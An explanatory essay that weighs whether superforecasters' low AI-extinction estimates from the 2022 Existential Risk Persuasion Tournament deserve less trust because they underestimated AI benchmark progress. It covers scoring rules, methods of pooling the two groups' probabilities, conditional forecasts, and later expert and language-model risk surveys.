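# Whether underestimating AI progress should discount superforecasters' low AI extinction estimates

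## The low extinction estimates and the missed AI forecasts

Superforecasters are people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics that have an answer within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on global dangers how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out this century. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

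The same tournament also included near-term questions, some of them about how quickly AI would improve. By mid-2025, several of the AI questions had been resolved. AI had done better than either group thought likely, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Anyone relying on the 0.38% estimate therefore has to consider that it comes from people with a proven general record who then did badly on AI.

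### How superforecasters earn the name

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led to victory in a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year, its organisers named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them on teams together for the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Typical questions were who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a certain country, according to Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger adds that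 superforecasters tend to stay accurate over time on such short-run questions.

The Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as large.) Real scores are well below 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in one round of ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model in the sample scored 0.101. A person who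 gave 72% to the right answer on every question would score about 0.08.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance gets the lowest expected score by saying 80%. The expected score is then 0.16, while rounding up to 100% raises it to 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and tournaments base payouts on such rules because forecasters then expect to earn less if they exaggerate.

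None of this helps much with a single question about a very unlikely event. If AI wipes out humanity by 2100, few if any people will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the forecast of 0.38% will earn a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the forecast of 3% a score of 0.0009, a difference that almost any other question would outweigh.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. About 500 people applied. Research assistants judged which applicants were experts on each subject, and the organisers chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, so there were more experts on AI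 than on climate change.

Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader who quotes the full report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Worry about extinction from AI is common in the effective altruism movement, so the experts' 3% estimate may partly reflect who signed up.

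There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but two early write-ups reverse these figures. One is a post on AI risk by Rose Hadshar and the institute, and the other is its companion, Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The first post also lists 88 superforecasters as having answered the AI risk questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

The tournament had four stages:

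1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and again asked for revisions.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and updated if it learned something new.

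Everyone answered the questions on existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, though some people answered all 45. At every stage participants wrote out the reasons for their forecasts, producing more than five million words in total. Karger, who followed the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and compared others to ten-year-olds quarrelling over something they did not understand. Commenters on the institute's announcement put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

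The organisers offered prizes for good written rationales. For short-run questions, they also set aside part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Such bonuses could not work for questions about 2100, since hardly anyone will change an answer today for a small payment at the end of the century. For these distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants gave their own belief, then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts in the field, and only the predictions earned a reward.

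There is some evidence that asking people to predict superforecasters' answers makes them more careful. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. Those who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as those whose pay depended on the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the institute's report mostly presents forecasters' own beliefs, so the 0.38% is what superforecasters said they thought, on a question where no payment depended on being right.

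*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If the groups had converged, there would be less need to ask whose estimate deserves more trust.

### What the two groups said about AI risk

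The organisers asked about two levels of harm. An AI extinction estimate is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or cuts the world population below 5,000, by a given year. An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar reports the medians below. Of the 80 experts, the table includes only the AI specialists.

| Estimate | Group | Sample size | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
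|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The AI experts' median estimate of AI extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030. The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million.

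The superforecasters and AI experts seem to disagree mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and less about how often one would end in extinction. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 is 18% of their estimate for catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25% of theirs. These ratios are only a rough guide, because medians from different questions cannot strictly be divided this way.

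Experts and superforecasters gave the same estimate for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100. There is a historical record to work from for these risks, and the experts' agreement here suggests they were not pessimistic about every risk. The superforecasters, for their part, took AI seriously. Their estimate for AI was lower than the experts', but it was the highest they gave for any single extinction risk, roughly five times their figure for nuclear war.

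Karger acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that these percentages could be too high or too low. In a separate survey of the public, according to a reader of the institute's announcement, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered the extinction estimates by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less prone to this effect, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but it was the employee's opinion rather than a measured result.

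### The AI questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, meaning that the answer was known. Four of them concerned the performance of AI systems on well-known tests. On the three benchmarks, participants had not simply said yes or no. They had given a spread of possible scores, and from that spread one can read off how much probability a group had placed on the result that came about. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

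| Outcome that occurred | What the test measures | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | Solving mathematics contest problems with free-form answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | Multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
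| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Writing proofs for the hardest school mathematics contest | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were poor. The experts gave each outcome less than an even chance, and gave less than one in ten to the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. But they gave all four higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by a factor of a little over two on QuALITY and nearly four on the Olympiad.

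Part of this was visible early. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with those on Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting site whose users had almost a year's more information. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. If the superforecasters were well calibrated, results would exceed that percentile only 5% of the time. The crowd gave 15% and 30% chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentiles, which were also too high but less so.

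Steinhardt also points out that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was a score of 55%. They had evidently not accounted for Minerva, a model that had already raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022. They may have run out of time, as Steinhardt acknowledges, and the experts may have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. But the superforecasters' estimates were still too low after they raised them in the later stage.

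Participants last updated all these forecasts on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. AI has since gone far beyond the four tests. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in the period covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and systems have kept improving.

The superforecasters' deficit is specific to AI. Across the full set of 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, they were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering on their own subjects. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant, while a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median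 participant. If the superforecasters trailed on AI but matched the experts overall, they must have done better on other topics, such as climate technology, where both groups expected too much but the experts expected more.

The two groups' similar accuracy doesn't show much skill, though, because individual forecasters in both failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule but not that they beat the trend rule. The 0.38% extinction estimate is a median of this kind, so it may be somewhat more reliable than the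 record of individual superforecasters suggests.

The estimates of extinction and catastrophe by 2100 in the first table won't be scored for decades, and within the tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear correlation with how much risk a person saw. The four AI forecasts in the second table have resolved, and the superforecasters did worse on them than the experts, whose estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity is about eight times as high. Is that a reason to trust the superforecasters' low extinction estimates less?

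## The argument for a discount and the two ways it can work

The case for trusting the superforecasters' estimate less rests on three premises:

1. The superforecasters misjudged how quickly AI would improve.
2. An AI extinction estimate depends on a judgement about how AI will develop.
3. People who misjudge some questions about a subject are more likely to be wrong about other questions on it.

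If all three premises hold, the 0.38% estimate deserves less trust than it would if the superforecasters had forecast AI well. The third often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, given the Forecasting Research Institute's results on the four AI questions. The second is true but incomplete, because the chance of extinction also depends on whether advanced AI systems turn dangerous, whether anyone stops them, how governments react, and how hard it is to kill everyone. The superforecasters could be wrong about how fast AI progresses but right about these other factors, some of which, such as wars and regulation, are close to what they have spent years forecasting.

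### Who makes the argument and who resists it

A footnote to AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an introductory answer by specialists and volunteers, makes a mild version of the argument. It suggests that the superforecasters' extinction estimates may be low "largely because they're confident that AI won't have transformative consequences soon". They gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, in the sense of producing economic growth of at least 15% in a year. As evidence against this belief, AISafety.info points out that they underestimated AI progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. It also expects both computing power per dollar and spending on training runs to easily exceed their 95th percentile estimates. The footnote does not call the superforecasters poor judges of risk.

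Some critics go much further and argue that superforecasters' views on AI should carry almost no weight. They agree that it can make sense to defer to people who have a good record on the exact subject, whose arguments hold up whenever one checks them, or who are far more intelligent than oneself. It can also make sense to defer to members of a profession like mathematics, where others can check the answers and people who keep getting them wrong don't last. The critics think superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They say that superforecasters have a bad record on AI and are selected less rigorously than mathematicians, and that many of their arguments just point to how rarely new technologies have threatened extinction.

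The complaint about the superforecasters' arguments is weaker than the complaint about their record. A critic who thinks advanced AI is more like a new species than a new technology will find the historical comparison irrelevant, but the two sides disagree partly about whether AI is like a new species. The critic can fairly reply that everyone has to judge arguments for themselves, but a neutral reader learns little from hearing that one side finds the other's arguments poor.

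Defenders of deferring to superforecasters say that most people are very bad at turning many vague considerations into a probability, and that superforecasters have shown they can do it. They add that an extinction forecast involves technology, economics, regulation and war, and that nobody, including AI experts, has a proven record across all of these. The more moderate defenders accept that the missed AI forecasts count against the superforecasters. They start from the superforecasters' general record and ask how much four bad results should change their confidence, which is a better question than whether to defer at all.

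A separate doubt concerns the long time horizon. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis which found that Metaculus forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon grows, and presents this as a reason to doubt that people who forecast elections well can forecast existential risk. But the AI experts were forecasting 2100 too, so this may justify less confidence in every estimate for that year, without favouring either group.

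### What a layperson can learn from a track record

Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) opens with the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently changed their minds about the pace of AI in opposite directions. The journalist asks how someone who knows less than either of them could work out who is right. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is a standard philosophical treatment of this problem. In it, a novice with no confidence in their own opinions on the subject must choose between two experts who contradict each other.

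Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Most of these don't help much with the tournament. The two groups argued for months without persuading each other. Both had credentials, though of different sorts, and agreement within a group counts for less if its members all learned from the same few people. Bias might matter more. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People whose careers depend on AI being dangerous, or on its being safe, might be similarly biased, but nobody has measured this here.

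Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even without expertise, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. The tournament's AI questions changed in the same way. Saying anything useful about future MATH scores took expertise in October 2022, but now anyone can look the scores up.

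For Goldman, the record must consist of earlier questions in the same domain of expertise, so a lot depends on how broadly one defines the domain. The superforecasters have a poor record on AI but a very good one on forecasting in general, which a few wrong forecasts of test scores barely change. A critic could also define the domain narrowly, as the behaviour of AI systems much more capable than people, in which case neither group had any record when it made its forecasts.

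Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) makes a half-joking case for defining the domain very broadly. People who don't want to learn economics could look for economists who believed, when it was still a fringe view, that humans had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. These economists have shown that they can pick out a true idea from competing claims, so perhaps one should trust their economics too.

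If general reasoning ability carries over like this, the superforecasters' success at forecasting elections counts in favour of their views on AI, just as their failure to forecast AI test scores counts against their views on extinction. Someone who accepts only the second inference needs a reason, and the reason available is that a mathematics score has more to do with AI risk than a foreign election does. But forecasting the score is still very different from forecasting extinction, because it requires knowledge of recent models and how fast they are improving rather than a view of what far more capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

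The superforecasters' bad record also does not mean that the AI experts have a good one. Goldman's definition requires an expert to know a substantial amount about the subject, not just to be somewhat less wrong than most people. Both groups did badly on the four questions, and although the AI experts' forecasts were better, that does not show that they know how AI will turn out.

In *Track Records*, Huang gives a further reason to be careful about deferring to people with the best records. He models a community of simulated scientists who are estimating the bias of a coin and have perfect information about each other's past accuracy. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates imperfectly on the result. In one version, they also average in the beliefs of the colleagues with the best records so far. That community ends up less accurate than one whose members rely on their own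 tosses, and worse at recognising its real experts, because everyone settles too early on the opinions of a few people. This effect can't have distorted the tournament scores, because the participants made their forecasts before any results were in. But it could arise now if readers all shift their trust to whoever did best on four questions.

### Correcting an estimate and discounting it

Suppose a surveyor measures a rectangular field as 50 metres by 40 and reports an area of 2,000 square metres. If the longer side is really 60 metres, anyone can correct the area to 2,400. Now suppose instead that nobody has checked this field's measurements, but the surveyor turns out to have made mistakes on several other fields. That is a reason to trust the 2,000 figure less, but it isn't enough to work out the true area, or even whether it is larger or smaller.

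The argument about superforecasters conflates these two responses. An input correction means replacing a forecaster's mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress and working out what risk they would then assign. A reliability discount means giving the forecaster's original estimate less weight.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that people will build AI capable of causing extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that such AI, if built, would cause extinction by then. Leaving aside less capable systems, the forecaster's extinction estimate is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%. If the evidence shows that the 20% should have been 80%, the estimate becomes 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6%. Raising the first probability further cannot push the estimate above 2%, because the forecaster still thinks that such AI would probably not cause extinction. Faster progress might also change the 2%, by leaving less time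 to prepare or more years for something to go wrong, but that needs a separate argument. Applying this calculation to the real superforecasters requires their conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities they gave assuming that powerful AI arrives.

Discounting the superforecasters' estimate can raise or lower a reader's own estimate, depending on what the reader relies on instead. Suppose a reader gives half the weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and half to a personal estimate of 0.1%, for an average of 0.24%. If the reader cuts the superforecasters' weight to a quarter because of their missed AI forecasts, the average falls to 0.17%. If the alternative is the AI experts' 3%, the same cut raises the average from 1.69% to about 2.35%. AISafety.info lists informed guesses about existential catastrophe ranging from under 1% to over 90%, so the choice of alternative can easily matter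 more than the size of the discount.

When forecasters' errors all go in the same direction, their other estimates may be off in that direction too. Where superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, they consistently underestimated it. That is a reason to raise their extinction estimate only if the same habit of mind produced both the slow forecasts and the low risk estimate. Discounting their estimate, which means giving it less weight, doesn't require that assumption.

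### Combining two estimates

Someone who gives some weight to both groups needs a rule for combining their numbers. There are two common ones. Let p₁ be the superforecasters' estimate, p₂ the experts', and w the weight on the superforecasters, between 0 and 1. The simpler rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

The other averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

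log(P / (1 − P)) = w × log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + (1 − w) × log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

With equal weights, the first rule gives (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%. For the second, the odds are about 0.0038 and 0.0309. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of their product, which is about 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on superforecasters | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
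|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 75% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 25% | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 0% | 3% | 3% |

The choice of averaging rule matters nearly as much as a large discount. Averaging log-odds at equal weights gives 1.07%, and halving the superforecasters' weight raises that to 1.80%. Switching to the other rule while keeping the weights equal raises it to 1.69%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simpler rule of averaging the probabilities. This is the right rule when one source is well calibrated and has taken everything into account, the other adds nothing, and the reader can't tell which is which. Each source's weight is then the chance that it is the good one, so lowering the superforecasters' weight means thinking it less likely that they are the group to listen to. Averaging log-odds also lets a single extreme estimate have a very large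 effect. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the log-odds average would drop to about 0.11%, while the ordinary average would only fall to 1.50%.

In a counterexample from a commenter on the same post, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. The ordinary average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Averaging log-odds gives roughly one in 20 million. Other commenters report that log-odds averages and medians beat ordinary averages on Metaculus questions, but that record can't show which rule is better for an event as rare as extinction.

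Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a more formal reason to prefer log-odds when everyone has the same information. If everyone interprets new evidence in the same way, the result should be the same whether they update before or after combining their estimates. Suppose a discovery multiplied everyone's odds of extinction by 100. With equal and fixed weights, averaging the two probabilities before updating gives 63%, while averaging them afterwards gives 52%. The log-odds rule gives 52% either way. The tournament comes fairly close to the shared-information case because participants spent months exchanging arguments, though they may not have absorbed every argument they heard. When people hold separate private evidence, neither rule is right, and the correct combined estimate may lie outside the range of the individual ones.

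Dietrich and List also identify a problem for anyone who wants to discount superforecasters on AI alone. If the weights in an ordinary average vary from one event to another, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%, even though it seems natural to give people more weight on subjects they know well. Suppose one group gives 0.4% to extinction from AI, 0.6% to extinction from other causes and 99% to survival, and another gives 3%, 3% and 94%. If the groups get equal weight except on AI, where the first gets only a quarter of the weight, the results are 2.35%, 1.8% and 96.5%, which add up to 100.65%. Rescaling removes this small excess but slightly changes the other probabilities, so a discount meant only for AI also affects the rest.

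A reader can both correct the superforecasters' estimate and discount it, but shouldn't count the same error twice. Once the reader has corrected their belief about AI's speed, a further discount makes sense only if that mistake also casts doubt on their other judgments. The discount also has a smaller effect after the correction. If a correction quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate to 1.52%, halving their weight from 50% to 25% would raise the arithmetic average from 2.26% to 2.63%, just over half the increase without the correction. This calculation keeps the experts' estimate at 3%, but they also underestimated AI, so their estimate may need correcting too.

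## How much the risk estimate moves when the speed of AI is corrected

Between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the tournament, its organisers sent participants a follow-up survey that included questions on how likely humanity was to die out if powerful AI arrived by 2070. An input correction can therefore use the forecasters' own numbers.

The survey used two definitions of powerful AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had changed the world about as much as that would. Transformative AI, as before, meant economic growth of more than 15% in a year. The medians below, from Hadshar's post on AI risk, cover 78 superforecasters and, depending on the question, 21 or 23 AI experts.

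| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because they cover only the people who answered the follow-up survey, who were a little less worried than the full groups.

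Assuming AGI by 2070 multiplies the superforecasters' estimate by 4.4, to 1%, and the experts' by 3, to 6%, so the gap between them narrows from about ninefold to sixfold. Assuming transformative AI instead also raises the superforecasters' estimate to 1%, but raises the experts' to only 3%, which narrows the gap to threefold. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 in the first case and to 2 in the second.

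If the full group of superforecasters had reacted in the same proportion, their estimate would have risen from 0.38% to about 1.7%. That is a large change for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. But 1.7% is still below the experts' uncorrected 3%, and the same adjustment would raise the experts' estimate to about 9%.

These numbers also test the explanation in AISafety.info's footnote that the superforecasters' extinction estimates are low largely because they doubted AI would transform the economy soon. They did doubt it, and dropping that doubt raises their estimate about fourfold. But superforecasters who assume this transformation still put humanity's chance of surviving the century at 99%, so most of their optimism must come from something else, such as their view of how dangerous powerful AI would be.

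### Raising the probability of AGI by degrees

Few people think that AGI by 2070 is certain, so a full correction to the conditional figure goes too far for most readers. A partial correction needs one more number, the risk a forecaster sees if AGI does not arrive by 2070. Let *a* be the probability of AGI by 2070, r₁ the extinction risk if it arrives and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is then:

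r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

In the same survey, according to Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and the AI experts gave it 20%. For the superforecasters, 0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r₀, so r₀ is about 0.11%. For the experts, 2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × r₀, and r₀ comes out at 1%. Keeping these risks fixed and changing only the probability of AGI gives:

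| Probability of AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters' risk by 2100 | AI experts' risk by 2100 | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each group forecast it (13% and 20%) | 0.23% | 2% | 8.9 |
| 20% for both | 0.29% | 2% | 7.0 |
| 50% for both | 0.55% | 3.5% | 6.3 |
| 80% for both | 0.82% | 5% | 6.1 |
| 100% for both | 1% | 6% | 6 |

In the second row, the superforecasters' estimate hardly changes when they adopt the experts' timelines. The two groups disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than their risk estimates might suggest. Their disagreement about what would happen after it arrived was much bigger.

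The experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress, so it would be unfair to correct only the superforecasters' estimate. Doing so while leaving the experts at 2% would shrink the gap to two-fold.

The same calculation for transformative AI, instead of AGI, accounts for only about a sixth of the superforecasters' total risk. They gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, and 3.8% of 1% is 0.04%. On these figures, oddly, most of the extinction risk they saw lay in futures where the economy never grows that fast, or does so only after 2070.

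### Weaknesses in the conditional answers

The follow-up survey was much less careful than the tournament. Participants earned nothing for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers with each other. ChatGPT was also released during the survey, after participants had made their unconditional estimates, so some of the increase may come from people who had changed their minds in between.

The wording of the extinction question also changed. Tournament participants had estimated the risk of extinction from AI specifically. In the survey, as Hadshar quotes it, they supposed that AGI had arisen and then answered "What is the probability of human extinction", with no mention of the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1%, the same figure they gave in the survey for a world with AGI. If they took the survey question literally, the assumption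 of AGI may not have raised their estimate at all. They probably had AI in mind, since the question began with AGI, and Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of AI risk. Still, the factor of 4.4 could easily be too high because of the change in wording.

Medians also need not obey the rules of probability, even when each forecaster's estimates do. Suppose three forecasters all think that extinction requires AGI. The first gives AGI a 90% chance and extinction a 1% chance if AGI arrives, for an overall risk of 0.9%. The second gives 10% and 10%, for a risk of 1%. The third gives 50% and 0.1%, for a risk of 0.05%. The median chance of AGI is 50% and the median conditional risk is 1%, which multiply to 0.5%, but the median overall risk is 0.9%. The values of r₀ above and the table built on them are therefore rough.

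Some answers in the survey were inconsistent, and the use of medians can't explain it. The AI experts' median probability for transformative AI by 2070 was 15%, but when asked plainly whether the world economy would pass the same growth threshold by 2100, their median was 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if each person had been consistent, the median for the later date could not have been lower. The superforecasters' median also fell, but by less, from 3.8% to 3%. Several people must have answered according to how the question was framed, and the drop from a nine-fold to a three-fold gap depends on 23 of them.

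The correction seems too small, because "by 2070" includes both AGI in 2030, which would leave 70 years until 2100, and AGI in 2069, which would leave 31. People who give AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 probably expect it to arrive late in that period if it does. When the survey extended the deadline from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters seem to have expected any disaster to take a long time. If asked to assume AGI in the 2030s, they might have given an estimate between 1% and 3% for 2100, but nobody asked them that.

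### From test scores to AGI

The survey's condition was AI that can replace all human labour, and none of the test results that surprised forecasters by 2025 amounts to that. On the tournament's own AGI question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute lists that question as due to resolve in 2030. The correction therefore has two steps. Surprising test scores should raise the probability of AGI by 2070, and a higher probability of AGI should raise the extinction estimate. The conditional forecasts help only with the second step.

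Some evidence suggests that the first step is weak for superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put their tournament forecasts into a model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The model estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on an economically transformative task. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters had said 3.75% when asked directly in the follow-up survey. The experts' gap was proportionally smaller, with 65% from the model and 16% when asked. An older model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compares the computing power AI needs with what people will be able to afford, gave about 35% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs.

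The definitions differ, since AI could match people on an important task without the economy growing by 15% in a year. The superforecasters may also have had good reasons to distrust such models. But if a forecaster already expected enough computing power for a roughly even chance of transformative AI and still said 3.75%, pessimism about technical progress was not the main reason. Such a forecaster could accept every benchmark result since 2022 and still doubt that the economy will change so much. Correcting the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress could therefore move their extinction estimate by much less than a factor of four.

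### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more recent forecasts on the same question from larger panels. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's roughly monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. This is a less extreme event than extinction, so the estimates can't be compared directly with the ones above.

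Panelists answered under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for the slow and rapid scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their unconditional medians.

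| Experts' AI catastrophe estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the estimate for 2100 by five. But a correction starts from what a forecaster already believes, so the second and third rows are the more relevant comparison. Between them, the estimate for 2100 doubles and the estimate for 2030 more than triples. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach 10% of the population, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

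The experts' median estimate for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10% with no assumption about AI progress and 15% assuming rapid progress. Their AI estimate rose by the same five points, so they appear to have added the extra AI risk to other risks rather than moved risk from one cause to another.

In an earlier wave, panelists forecast that 23% of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI progress. That figure does not show how likely the panel thinks the scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first treated it as a probability, and the institute revised the text after readers pointed out the mistake.

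The comparison with 2022 matters more for anyone choosing between the two groups. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about AI's speed. The 2026 experts, who were different people recruited in a different way, put it at 10% even assuming that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030. At least among experts, who is asked seems to affect the estimate about as much as any plausible correction for speed.

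The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts by leading language models, each of which searches the web and submits probabilities with a short justification. At its launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median forecast of AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, somewhat higher than the LEAP experts' forecasts at each date. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

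Each model also forecast the highest score any AI system would have in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. It then gave a new catastrophe forecast on the assumption that the score would land at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

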